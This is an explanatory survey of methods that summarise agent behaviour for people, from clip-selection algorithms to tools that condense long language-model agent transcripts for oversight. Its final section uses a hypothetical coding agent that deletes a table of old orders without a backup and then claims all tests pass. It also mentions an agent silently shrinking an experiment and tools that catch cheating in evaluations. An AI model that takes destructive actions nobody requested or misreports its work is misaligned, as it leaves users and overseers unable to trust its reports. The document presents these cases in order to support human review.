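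The researchers found that the result probably depended on which kinds of manoeuvre people had seen. Those who had seen the car merge ahead of another car, but never behind one, did worse on questions about merging behind than people who had seen no merging at all. They seem to have concluded that the car always merged ahead. The researchers therefore made the program include every kind of manoeuvre. Its clips then did significantly better than purely random ones (p = 0.049), but random clips that covered every manoeuvre did not (p = 0.159).

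The case for modelling the viewer is therefore fairly weak. For the first comparison, the researchers used the same data to pick the best of five models, and they acknowledge that they didn't correct the last result for the number of tests they ran. They also report a p-value of 0.07 for the overall effect of covering every manoeuvre, but their F-value of 1.82 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.18. Still, the finding about merging is useful to anyone making a summary, because it suggests that a one-sided example can mislead people more than no example.

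*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a later method that also accounts for what the viewer already expects. Suppose a robot has only a small penalty for driving through mud, but the viewer expects it to take a long detour. A clip of the robot driving straight through is then very informative, because it puts an upper limit on how large the penalty can be.

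### Viewers who copy similar cases

People may predict an agent's actions directly from examples, without thinking about rewards. Someone who has seen an agent prescribe a drug to one patient may expect it to prescribe the same drug to a similar patient. Machine-learning researchers call this *imitation learning*.

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, built summaries for both kinds of viewer. For the viewer who infers rewards, their program chose short runs that ruled out as many wrong rewards as possible. For the viewer who imitates, it repeatedly added the example that left the fewest wrong predictions about the other states.

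They then simulated viewers of both kinds and gave each kind both summaries. One test used a grid of coloured tiles, where the agent's reward depended on the tile's colour. From the grid summaries that the researchers later showed to people, simulated viewers correctly predicted 63% or 91% of the agent's other actions when the summary suited their way of reasoning, but only 20% or 24% when it didn't. In a small version of Pac-Man, however, viewers who inferred rewards did about as well with the summary meant for imitators as with their own.

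In the human study, 147 people each saw one summary and predicted nine further actions by the agent. Some worked with the grid. Others saw a simulation of HIV treatment under a disguised name, in which the agent used six blood measurements to decide whether to give each of two drugs.

| | HIV treatment | Coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions with the imitation summary | 45% | 38% |
| Right predictions with the reward summary | 33% | 37% |
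| Right predictions expected from guessing | 25% | 20% |
| People who described imitating | 78% | 15% |
| People who described inferring a reward | one person | 27% |

In the HIV task, nearly everyone who described a clear method had compared blood tests with those in the examples, and the summary built for imitators worked significantly better. Lage and colleagues conclude that matching a summary to the way people reason can help, but the study supports this only for imitators. On the grid, people who described inferring a reward did no better with the summary designed for them, although they were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described imitating. The HIV summaries also differed in layout, with one showing separate cases and the other short sequences, so the choice of cases may not explain the whole difference.

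A designer would struggle to know in advance which summary to make. Lage and colleagues suspect that people imitate more when a task is unfamiliar, but even on the same grid different people used different methods. Some also relied on features the agent ignored. A few thought the agent was heading for the middle of the screen, even though the instructions said it navigated only by colour.

### Critical states

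Rules that don't model the viewer's reasoning avoid this difficulty. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) proposed showing people an agent's *critical states*, in which it strongly prefers a few actions to all the others. They gave two definitions. A state is critical if

entropy of the policy's action probabilities < threshold

or if

highest Q-value − average Q-value > threshold

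Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. If a car picks each of four actions with a probability of 0.25, the entropy is 2 bits. If it brakes with a probability of 0.97 and picks each of the others with a probability of 0.01, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Defining critical states as those with low entropy requires no Q-values, but it works only if the agent acts fairly randomly when its choice doesn't matter. Many trained agents nearly always choose the same action in a given state, which would make every state look critical. The researchers avoided this with a training method that rewards randomness as well as success, but they still found the definition based on Q-values more reliable.

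That definition resembles state importance in HIGHLIGHTS but uses the average Q-value instead of the lowest. Suppose a car has ten possible actions on an empty motorway, nine worth 50 and one, swerving into the barrier, worth −50. HIGHLIGHTS gives this state an importance of 100. The average Q-value is 40, so the new score is 10. In an emergency where one action is worth 50 and the other nine are worth −50, HIGHLIGHTS again gives 100, but the new score is 90. Using the average therefore distinguishes states where only one action is bad from states where only one action is good.

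Huang and colleagues also wanted viewers to notice a weak agent's mistaken Q-values, whereas in a HIGHLIGHTS summary those values are a defect. If a car treats an empty pedestrian crossing as critical, or never treats a red light as critical, a person who knows how to drive can see that it has learned the task incorrectly.

In the first study, 72 people judged agents playing Pong, a simple game in which a paddle hits a ball. People trusted the agent significantly less if they saw it take a wrong action in a critical state. Their trust did not fall significantly if the agent treated a harmless state as critical, or if a critical state was missing from the summary. A missing state is ambiguous. If a summary of a driving agent shows no red light, the agent may ignore red lights, or the summary may just have had no room for one.

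The second study compared two driving programs. They crashed about equally often, once per 700 steps and once per 640, but the weaker one failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Sixty people saw ten critical states from each program, ten random states from each, or a one-minute video of each. To avoid repetition, the researchers sorted each program's most critical 10% of states into ten groups of similar states and showed the most critical state from each group.

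People who saw the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the weaker program than from the stronger one. The other groups did not distinguish between the two. Trust ratings followed the same pattern, but the difference was not significant. People who saw the critical states were also less inclined than the other groups to take control from either program, on average across seven critical situations, although the weaker program failed in at least two of them. The summaries helped people tell the programs apart, but may have left them too willing to trust the weaker one.

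### Rare, uncertain and difficult moments

All of these rules use a single standard for choosing moments. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, proposed several and tested what each one led people to believe. Their main "interestingness elements" were:

- frequent and infrequent situations, from counts of how often the agent visited each state
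- certain and uncertain situations, from how evenly it had spread its choices between actions
- *maxima* and *minima*, states that the agent values at least as highly, or at most as highly, as every state that could come next
- a likely sequence of actions leading from a minimum to a maximum

A minimum is typically a tight spot, such as a gap between speeding cars, and a maximum is a success. A critical-states summary leaves out the uncertain situations, because an agent that spreads its choices evenly has high entropy. Huang and colleagues take this even spread to mean that the choice doesn't matter, while Sequeira and Gervasio take it to mean that the agent doesn't know what to do and may need help. Either can be true, and a clip alone may not show which.

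They tested the elements with Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a busy road and then a river by jumping between floating logs. One agent played well. A second could see cars from so far away that it became overcautious, and a third had learned to avoid water so strongly that it never crossed the river. Seventy-seven people watched clips of all three side by side, believing that the players were human, and rated how far each player could get and how much help it needed.

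The researchers then measured how far people's ratings of the three agents differed from the agents' actual performance, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different):

| Clips shown | Ability to reach high levels | Need for help |
|---|---|---|
| Four frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Four infrequent situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Two of each | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One sequence from minimum to maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |
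| One clip of each of six elements | 0.52 | 0.24 |

People who saw frequent situations could accurately judge which agent could get furthest but not which needed help, while those who saw infrequent situations did the reverse. A mixture of the two worked well for both questions. People who saw only minima underrated the best agent and thought that all three failed about equally.

Combining all six elements gave people a poor picture of the agents. Sequeira and Gervasio think that such varied clips confused people, and that too many of the clips showed unusual or uncertain moments. They suggest telling viewers what each clip is an example of, but did not test this.

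The table covers only comparisons between agents. No summary gave people an accurate idea of what was wrong with the agent that feared water. People thought it needed practice everywhere, but its main problem was getting onto the logs.

### Landmarks that every run passes

A summary can also outline the whole task. In *TLdR*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2020) built such outlines from *landmarks*, facts that become true at some point on every successful run. Their example is a digital assistant that plans a trip to the airport, allowing for delays at each stage. The full policy has too many branches for a traveller to read, so the summary lists only what happens on every branch: she reaches the station, then the shuttle stop, the airport and the gate, and finally boards the plane.

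A landmark can belong to the task or to the policy. Everyone who catches a flight must reach the airport, so the airport is a landmark of the task. Only some policies always involve a taxi, so the taxi is a landmark of those policies, and the traveller can learn from it something particular to this assistant's plan. In one set of test problems, the policies could reach nearly 4,000 states on average. The tasks had no landmarks apart from the start and the goal, but the policies had about six.

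The program finds landmarks by building a simplified problem in which each step achieves everything that any of its possible outcomes could achieve, and facts stay true once they become true. Existing planning software then identifies the facts that every solution needs. Every successful run of the real policy is also a solution to the simplified problem, so these facts must be landmarks of the policy. The program may miss some landmarks this way, but it can find them all by using a larger version of the problem.

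In their user study, people read descriptions of two policies and chose four facts from a list of 13 to include in a summary. The researchers kept the answers of 41 people. Of these people's 164 choices, 76% were landmarks, compared with about 42% expected from random choice. So landmarks resemble what people would put in a summary themselves. The study did not test whether reading landmarks helps people understand or predict an agent.

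Landmarks also leave out everything that happens on only some runs, including the agent's response to most emergencies. If nothing in a task is random, every run is the same and every step becomes a landmark, so the summary is as long as the run. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* instead groups states by how the policy moves between them, then uses those movements to identify "strategic states".

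### Letting the viewer ask

These summaries might not address a viewer's particular worry. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets viewers request clips instead. They use drop-down menus to describe how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. For example, a viewer could ask to see a car that starts in lane 1 behind another car, has no car in front of it at some point, and finishes in lane 4.

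The system translates her request into a formula of temporal logic, a logic with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It searches a library of recorded runs for a point where a matching clip could end, then works backwards to find where the clip starts. After watching the results, she can change the request and try again. The menus for the driving simulation allow 30,000 different requests.

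The designers first let people ask for clips in their own words, but requests such as "The Frog can jump longer" were too vague for the system to use. The menus avoid this problem by limiting requests to facts that an expert has defined in advance, so people can't ask about fog, for example, unless the expert included it.

Amitai and colleagues report that people without special training could understand and write requests. In a second study, people with some knowledge of AI did better at finding an agent's faults with ASQ-IT than with a fixed summary. They also formed their own theories about the agent and tested them. ASQ-IT suits someone who has already noticed something odd, such as a frog that sometimes hops backwards for no obvious reason. A newcomer may not know what to ask, and a request may return no clips only because the situation never came up in the recordings.

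### What each rule would show of one car

Suppose a car's recordings contain five kinds of moment. It spends most of its time cruising on an empty road. When a lorry stops suddenly in front of it, it brakes. When it has to merge, it speeds up and goes ahead of the other car. It has met fog twice, and slowed down only once. Every journey passes through the same toll gate. With room for one clip, the rules would probably choose as follows:

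| Rule | Likely clip | What it needs | What it assumes about the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward inference | Merging ahead | Candidate rewards, and how the car would drive under each | Infers the car's priorities and plans from them |
| Imitation | Cruising | The car's actions, and a measure of how similar states are | Expects the same action in similar situations |
| Critical states | Braking for the lorry | Q-values or action probabilities | Knows which moments should matter and what to do in them |
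| Rare or uncertain situations | Fog | Counts of states and actions | Won't mistake a rare event for a typical one |
| Landmarks | Toll gate | A full model of the task and the policy | Wants an outline and needs little prior knowledge |
| Requests | Whatever the viewer asks for | Recordings and a list of defined facts | Knows what to ask |

The man choosing between two driving programs could use ASQ-IT with only recordings, but a landmark summary would require a complete model of the roads and traffic, which nobody has. Of the clips in the table, the merge would help him most if one program goes ahead and the other waits. A rule that selects moments where the two programs act differently would find it more directly.

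## Can summaries compare agents, cover teams or be put into words?

The man choosing between two driving programs could watch a HIGHLIGHTS summary of each, but the summaries might look almost identical. Two competent programs would probably treat the same moments as important, such as a lorry stopping suddenly ahead, and respond in the same way. If the summaries showed different situations, he might see how one program merges and how the other handles fog, but he couldn't compare the two programs in either situation.

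*I Don't Think So* describes DISAGREEMENTS, an algorithm Amitai and Amir designed to help people choose between two agents. It runs both agents from the same states and shows the viewer where they act differently.

### Finding and ranking the differences

One agent, the *Leader*, acts in a simulator. At every step, the algorithm checks which action the other agent, the *Disagreer*, would take. If the two actions differ, the algorithm saves the state and lets the Disagreer continue alone from there for a few steps. It then restores the saved state, and the Leader carries on. After ten simulated runs, the agents swap roles, because the Leader's choices determine which situations come up.

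This can produce far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the algorithm ranks them by where they lead:

importance = | value of the Leader's last state − value of the Disagreer's last state |

The value of a state is the sum of the two agents' highest Q-values there. Since the agents may have learned on different scales, the algorithm first rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1. The table applies the formula to three invented disagreements between driving programs A and B.

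| Disagreement | Value where A ends up (A's estimate + B's) | Value where B ends up (A's estimate + B's) | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A overtakes on the left, B on the right | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0 |
| A brakes early for a lorry, B too late | 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | 1.2 |
| A merges ahead of a car, B waits | 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | 0 |

Amitai and Amir compare outcomes because each agent may rate the other's action as poor even when the choice makes no difference a few seconds later. Overtaking, for example, scores zero because both cars end up in the same place.

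The merge also scores zero, although it may be what the buyer most needs to see. A values being ahead and B values keeping its distance, so their estimates cancel out. The formula gives high scores when both agents agree that one of them has ended up somewhere worse, so it is better at revealing differences in skill than in priorities. A designer could avoid this by calculating the gap separately for each agent and adding the two gaps. The merge would then score 1.0, and the other two scores would stay the same.

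The rescaling can also distort the ranking. Suppose one program has a Q-value of −1,000 for a crash and values between 0 and 100 for everything else. After rescaling, all its other values lie between 0.91 and 1, so they hardly affect the ranking.

The algorithm fills a five-clip summary with the highest-ranked disagreements, leaving out those that overlap too much. Each clip shows both agents on screen at once, marked with rectangles of different colours.

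### Did people choose better?

Amitai and Amir first tested the summaries with 74 people and three agents that had learned to play Frogger. The best agent averaged 110,000 points. An agent that was worse at seeing approaching cars averaged 55,000, and one with half as much training averaged 50,000. One group of participants watched a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent, and the other watched the disagreements. Everyone then chose the better agent in each pair and earned ten cents for each right answer.

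People who saw the disagreements were right significantly more often for all three pairs (p ≈ 0.00002 for each pair that included the best agent and p = 0.018 for the remaining pair).

The HIGHLIGHTS group struggled even though the best agent scored twice as much as either of the others. Some participants thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one clip showed its frog leaping between logs. Pac-Man viewers had also based their choices on single clips.

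This was a large improvement over a method that had worked well elsewhere. But DISAGREEMENTS both chose different moments and showed the agents together, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The ranking of the two weaker agents is also uncertain, because it depends on a difference of 5,000 points over ten games each.

The second experiment tested whether people could recognise an agent's priorities. Forty-five people used both kinds of summary to compare cars on a simulated highway. One car was rewarded for speed and for keeping clear of the vehicle in front, another for staying away from all nearby vehicles, and another for speed and driving in the right-hand lane. Participants said which car in a pair showed more of a particular trait.

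For one of the two pairs, people did significantly better with the disagreements (p = 0.014), but this was largely luck. The HIGHLIGHTS clips of the car that avoided all traffic happened to show it only in the right-hand lane, which the other car preferred. For the other pair, people did somewhat worse on one question with the disagreements (p = 0.187). In those clips, the car that kept clear of the vehicle in front had an empty lane, so it drove fast and seemed to give little weight to distance.

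Amitai and Amir conclude that their method is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for conveying differences in behaviour, but a non-significant difference among 45 people does not establish that. The ranking formula may partly explain the result, since these cars differed in their priorities and such differences can cancel out.

Neither experiment found a significant difference in confidence or satisfaction between the two methods, even though people in the Frogger experiment were much more accurate when shown the disagreements.

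The man with the two driving programs would need a simulator that can run both programs and return to a saved moment. He could find the disagreements without Q-values, because he would only have to compare the actions the programs choose. To rank the disagreements, he would need Q-values or some other measure of the outcome, such as the distance to the nearest car.

### What did the team do?

Several agents may also work together on one task. In a *decentralised* team, each agent follows its own policy and sees only its own surroundings. No shared clock records the order in which the agents finished their tasks.

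*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises such a team with a *Hasse diagram*. Each box is a task, labelled with the agents that completed it, and an arrow from one task to another means that the first came earlier.

Suppose robot 1 clears some rubble and then lifts a beam with robot 2. Robot 2 puts out a fire before the lift and carries out a victim after it. The algorithm reads one robot's list at a time, adding a box for each new task and an arrow from each task to that robot's next one. When it finds the beam on robot 2's list, it adds robot 2's name to the existing box. The diagram then has arrows from the rubble to the beam, from the fire to the beam, and from the beam to the victim. There is no arrow between the rubble and the fire, because neither list shows which came first.

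The algorithm then removes redundant arrows. If robot 3 helped to clear the rubble and later helped to carry the victim, its list would produce an arrow from the rubble straight to the victim. The path through the beam already shows that order, so the algorithm removes the direct arrow. Boggess and colleagues prove that no path through a diagram contradicts the order in which any agent worked, and that each agent's complete list appears on at least one path.

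They compared this with an existing method for single agents, which they adapted by drawing a separate chart for each agent and highlighting its most likely sequence of tasks. Such charts can mislead because the most likely choices of individual agents may rarely occur together. Suppose two robots behave as follows in 100 runs:

| Robot 1 starts with | Robot 2 starts with | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Victim | 45 |
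| Victim | Fire | 45 |
| Fire | Fire | 10 |

In 90 of 100 runs, one robot or the other goes straight to the victim. But each robot starts with the fire in 55 runs, so both charts highlight the fire, and an operator would conclude that the robots usually tackle it together and leave the victim until later.

Twenty people recruited through university mailing lists answered six questions with each method. The questions were about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another. People averaged 4.25 right answers with the new method and 3.1 with the separate charts, a significant difference. They also rated the new method significantly higher for completeness, but not on the other six ratings.

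The new method showed participants a table of who did what and a list of rules about the order of tasks, rather than the diagrams themselves, for each of the three most common plans in 100 runs. The separate charts looked like flowcharts, so some of the improvement may come from replacing flowcharts with tables and rules. However, the charts also lacked information about how the robots' tasks fitted together.

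Showing the most common plans works only if some plans recur. In a test with nine agents and seven tasks, all 100 runs produced different diagrams, so no plan was more common than any other. Boggess and colleagues point out that the number of arrows in these diagrams took only six different values. However, diagrams with the same number of arrows can describe quite different plans.

They also report that their diagrams average eight boxes for this team, compared with 534 in the separate charts. But each diagram covers one run, while the charts cover all 100. An operator who wanted to know everything the team might do would have to look through 100 small diagrams instead of one set of large charts.

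### Robots that describe themselves

A person who finds a robot at her office door can't tell by looking which way it came. In *Verbalization*, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016) proposed that robots narrate their journeys. Veloso (2017) defines verbalization as the process by which a robot converts its own experience into language, and lists questions the robot might answer, such as which path it took, what happened by the lift and why it is late.

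A narration can vary in abstraction, specificity and locality. Abstraction is the kind of terms the robot uses, such as map coordinates or room names. Specificity is how much detail it gives. Locality is the part of the journey it describes. A visitor might want one sentence about the whole trip, while an engineer investigating a delay might want every movement near the lift, with coordinates.

Language models now do some of this writing. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024) presents RONAR, which uses a language model to narrate a robot's experiences from several kinds of data. Its narrations let people help the robot recover from failures more efficiently.

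A narration describes what a robot did on one occasion. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) instead addresses questions about the robot's policy, such as when it performs a certain action. The method describes states in simplified terms, finds the shortest logical rule that fits the robot's behaviour, and turns the rule into a sentence.

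For example, suppose a factory robot picks up a part in only two situations. In both, a part is on the belt and the gripper is empty, but a warning light is on in one and off in the other. The light makes no difference, so the rule can leave it out. The robot can then answer, "I pick up a part when one is on the belt and my gripper is empty."

Boggess and colleagues extended this approach to teams, where the order of some tasks is unknown. Their explanations use "may" when the diagrams don't show whether a task has to come first. In a study, 21 people gave significantly more right answers with these explanations than with a version that merged separate explanations for each agent and had no "may" conditions. But in a simulated warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks, the answers to "when" questions contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones, so they would be accurate but of little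 use to an operator.

### How SySLLM writes a summary

Questions help people who know what to ask. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, used a language model to describe an agent's whole policy without being asked anything specific. They tested it in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In one of these, called Unlock, the agent has 70 steps to find a key and open a door. Their system works as follows:

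1. The agent plays 50 games.
2. A program with fixed rules describes in words what the agent sees and does at each step, such as a key to its left and a turn towards it.
3. The system stores these descriptions in a log, with the game, the step and the reward so far.
4. The language model receives the log, an explanation of the task, and instructions to look for recurring patterns, give figures such as success rates, and work out how far the agent can see.
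5. The language model writes ten different summaries. A second model converts each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the system averages the ten lists.
6. The system keeps the summary that is fifth closest to the average. The closest summaries tend to be general and the most distant ones more specific, so the researchers chose one from the middle.

*From Actions to Words*, the 2026 version of this work, adds a way to handle logs that are too long for the language model. The system divides the log into parts, summarises each one, and then summarises the summaries. The researchers used this for Crafter, a survival game in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools.

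The user study used three agents that played Unlock. The goal-directed agent had a wide view and opened the door in 93% of games. The short-sighted agent saw only a three-by-three area and succeeded in 77%. The random agent never succeeded.

The researchers recruited 200 people and kept the answers of 192. Each person watched two minutes of either the goal-directed or the short-sighted agent, then rated a written SySLLM summary and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of that agent. The written summary scored higher on all eight scales, including clarity, completeness and accuracy, and 75.5% of people preferred it.

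The study's design may partly explain this preference. Participants had all watched a long video of the agent before seeing either summary, so the highlights gave them more video while the text gave them information in a new form. On one scale, they rated whether the summary added insights not apparent from the video. People who had never seen the agent might not prefer the text so strongly.

In the other task, participants saw one kind of summary and picked the matching agent from three 20-second videos, once for each of the three agents. Both groups did better than guessing, and they did not differ significantly for any agent. The odds ratios were 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, so the differences did not consistently favour one kind of summary.

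*From Actions to Words* describes people given the text as "performing equally well or better", but these results don't support a claim that strong. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident than those who watched the highlights, but not significantly more accurate.

### Patterns that are not in the data

The main objection to written summaries is that a language model can describe a nonexistent pattern in an agent's behaviour as fluently as a real one, so a reader who sees only the text cannot tell which it is.

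The researchers published a full summary of the goal-directed agent, and it has several faults. The language model wrote that it had analysed 70 games, although the log held 50. The figure may come from the limit of 70 steps per game. The model also inferred that the agent had a limited range of vision and suggested expanding it, although this was the agent with the wide view. At its usual success rate, the agent would have failed in three or four of the 50 games, but the summary omits how often it failed and why.

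To check for invented patterns, the researchers asked six graduate students with experience of training such agents to watch two minutes of each agent and write their own summaries. They then broke all the summaries into single claims and calculated two scores:

- *Recall* is the share of the experts' claims that also appeared in the SySLLM summary.
- *Precision* is the share of SySLLM's claims that the experts accepted, including claims they had not made themselves.

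A partial match counted as half a match. In the 2026 version, precision and recall both averaged 0.84 across eight agents. The researchers describe both scores as consistently above 0.8, but recall was 0.69 for the goal-directed agent, and precision was 0.77 for an agent that dodged moving obstacles. They also conclude that the summaries contained little invented material. But at a precision of 0.84, a summary of ten claims would typically contain one or two that the experts rejected, or about three that they only partly accepted.

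All the experts rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path". Nobody watching a video can see an agent check for walls. But the experts may have accepted claims that merely sounded plausible, because they saw only a small part of the agent's play and judged many of the claims after reading them.

The results for a random agent in Crafter suggest that this happened. The language model wrote that this agent acted in consistent patterns and often used an action that does nothing. An agent that picks every action with equal probability has neither tendency, yet the experts gave this summary a precision of 0.93, the highest of the eight. SySLLM did better with the random agent in Unlock, whose behaviour it correctly described as unstructured.

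Choosing a typical summary from ten attempts can remove an error that appears in only one of them, but not one that the language model makes in most of them. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations old as of 2026. Newer models may make fewer errors, but they still make some. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), AI readers confirmed invented restrictions in 1.2–2.4% of the readable summaries that language-model agents wrote for their successors.

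An explanation of *why* an agent acts is even harder to check. Some participants liked the text because it explained the agent's odd turns, which the video did not. One thought the text revealed the agent's code, including a strategy of always turning right at a wall. But the agent's policy was a small neural network with no such rule written in it. The language model was given only a log of what the agent saw and did, so its account of the agent's reasons was a guess. The rule might still predict the agent's turns quite well, but a reader who mistakes it for the program will expect the agent to follow it everywhere.

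### What clips and sentences leave out

A clip shows exactly how an agent moved, including details that nobody thought to describe. For example, a viewer can see that a car braked late and stopped very close to a lorry. But the clip doesn't show whether the car always brakes late, and no number of clips can show that it never does something.

A sentence can convey both, for example that a car braked late in 12 of 50 encounters and never left its lane. But a written summary can include only what the log contains. If the rules for describing each step record that the car braked but not how close it came to a collision, the language model cannot report the near miss. Written summaries also tend to attribute motives to movements. A viewer of the Frogger clip had to decide whether a frog leaping between logs was indecisive, while a reader would be given that judgement as fact.

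Admoni and colleagues suggest combining the two by attaching clips to each pattern in the text. One matching clip would be a weak check, because even a random agent sometimes turns towards a key. It would be stronger to count in the log how often the pattern held and attach a clip of a case where it didn't. The man choosing between two driving programs could then read that one of them usually waits when merging, see how often it did, and watch what happened when it didn't.

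## How are long runs of language-model agents summarised for people?

SySLLM uses a language model to describe a small agent in a grid world. In many newer agents, a language model also chooses the actions. A user types a request, and the agent searches files, writes code and runs commands. When it reports back, sometimes many hours later, the user has to judge work that nobody watched.

Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents worked for a few minutes to more than 19 hours at a time. All 12 had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. One found out by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000.

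### What a run leaves behind

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, describe the record of a coding run as a sequence:

request, (messages 1, tool calls 1, outputs 1), …, (messages k, tool calls k, outputs k), final message

The agent's messages contain its plans, assumptions and reasons. Tool calls are its actions, such as opening a file or running a test, and the outputs are their results. In the final message, the agent tells the user what it did.

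Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a bookshop's monthly sales report run faster without changing its figures. The run takes 200 rounds:

| Rounds | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | Read the code |
| 41–110 | Tried storing the results of earlier reports, but gave up because two tests kept failing |
| 111–160 | Rewrote the database query |
| 161 | Deleted a table of old orders, which it mistook for a leftover from its first attempt |
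| 162–200 | Ran all 40 tests again; 38 passed, and the test program skipped two that needed the deleted table |

In its final message, the agent tells the developer that the report now runs ten times faster and all tests pass. To find out what is wrong with this, the developer would have to read the full transcript, which can be longer than most novels. According to *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*, a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

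HIGHLIGHTS ranks moments by Q-values, which language-model agents usually don't have, so it can't pick out the important rounds. A language model calculates how probable each next token is, not how much reward each possible command would bring.

Adding Q-values would not solve the problem, because the agent's actions are open-ended. The agent could delete the whole project in almost any round and word most commands in several ways, so gaps between Q-values would be as unhelpful as they can be with Pac-Man's redundant moves. Entropy, which some critical-states summaries use, has a similar weakness, because it may be high only because the model could word the same command in several ways.

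### Turning the record into a summary

Most summarising programs therefore use a second language model to judge from the text what matters. A typical program might handle the bookshop run as follows:

1. It splits the record into parts short enough for the model to read carefully. It should cut where the work changes direction, and never between a command and its output, or the model might describe a command without knowing that it failed.
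2. The model describes each part in a sentence or two, using the tool calls and outputs as well as the agent's messages.
3. The program groups similar events. The many edits and failed tests in rounds 41–110 become one entry about an abandoned approach.
4. It flags decisions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data, sending an email or making a payment. A fixed list of commands would catch an ordinary deletion, but the model has to find one hidden inside a longer script.
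5. It links each claim to the passage behind it. The claim that all tests pass leads to the test output, which shows that two tests never ran, so the program corrects the claim.

The developer might then receive four lines:

- The report runs ten times faster (round 190).
- Storing earlier results did not work (rounds 41–110).
- The agent deleted a table of old orders without making a backup (round 161).
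- 38 of 40 tests passed, and two did not run (round 195).

Luo and colleagues tested whether organising the record of an agent's work helps reviewers find problems in its code, using AI programs rather than people as reviewers. The reviewers examined 339 pieces of code with 882 known problems. Given only the code changes and the surrounding project, they found 23.0% of the problems on average. Adding the full record raised this to 25.9%, but it helped in only four of the six combinations of coding agent and review program. When the record was organised into an "evidence-linked map", they found 30.4%. With a simpler version based on the agent's messages, which used less text, they found 29.0%.

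So organising the record helped more than just supplying it. But the percentages don't account for false alarms, and the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, both compiled the list of known problems and did the reviewing. People tire of reading, so they might benefit more from a shorter version than a model would, or they might miss different things.

Other tools look for patterns across many runs. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system from the research organisation Transluce for finding unexpected behaviour and faulty tasks. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains how a model can check each transcript separately for one behaviour, such as trying to open files that don't exist. A second step groups the cases by cause. Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes reports that cite every run behind each claim.

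Docent can reveal behaviour that a success rate would hide. *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)* mentions that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote nonsense about "chestnut facts" after repeatedly failing a task. Meng and colleagues, who developed Docent, say it helps users find such problems in minutes, but nobody seems to have published a measured comparison of people working with and without it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also uses AI tools to read transcripts and find cheating in evaluations, as its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes.

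A summary of many runs shows people how a language-model agent tends to behave, as a policy summary does for a driving program. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) compared 143,209 runs and found that agents with nearly the same results could work in consistently different ways. Someone choosing between two coding agents would not see these differences in the agents' scores.

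### What the tools help people do

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) measured how well people could find facts in the record of an agent's run. Their interface shows reasoning, tool calls and outputs in different styles, and includes a timeline. Eight people each answered 14 or 15 questions about one run using AgentGUI and about another using an ordinary dashboard. They averaged 90 seconds per question and 93% accuracy with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. One low score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of the gap in accuracy.

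People were quizzed on specific facts and told where in the interface to look. The results show that they could look things up faster, but not that they would notice an unexpected deletion without being asked about it.

Suh and colleagues built Atlas to help with that harder task. The system draws a run as a tree, with branches for the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and links them to the papers, experiments and findings the run produced. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on topics of their own, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary workspace with a chat log. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items each.

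The median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the ordinary workspace. Median workload was 8.8 out of 20 with Atlas and 12.0 with the ordinary workspace. The chat log contained the same rejected options, but people struggled to find them there. Eight participants used the options in the tree as ideas for what to do next. However, three people found it easier to keep their place in the ordinary workspace.

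These ratings measure how well people thought they understood the runs. Suh and colleagues did not test whether those judgements were accurate, and viewers of HIGHLIGHTS summaries often misjudged how well they understood an agent.

### Finding where a run went wrong

An error may show up far from its cause. Near the end of the bookshop run, the test program skipped two tests because the agent had deleted a table more than 30 rounds earlier. An even earlier mistake may have led the agent to confuse that table with its own leftovers.

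*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool from Microsoft for tracing such errors in teams of agents. It saves each agent's state before every message. A user can return to an earlier point, edit a message and see whether the run turns out differently, much as DISAGREEMENTS returns to a saved state to try a second agent's action. The restored state is only approximate. For example, a web-browsing agent goes back to the right page and scroll position, but the website may have changed. In the bookshop run, returning to round 160 would not bring back the deleted table unless the saved state included the database.

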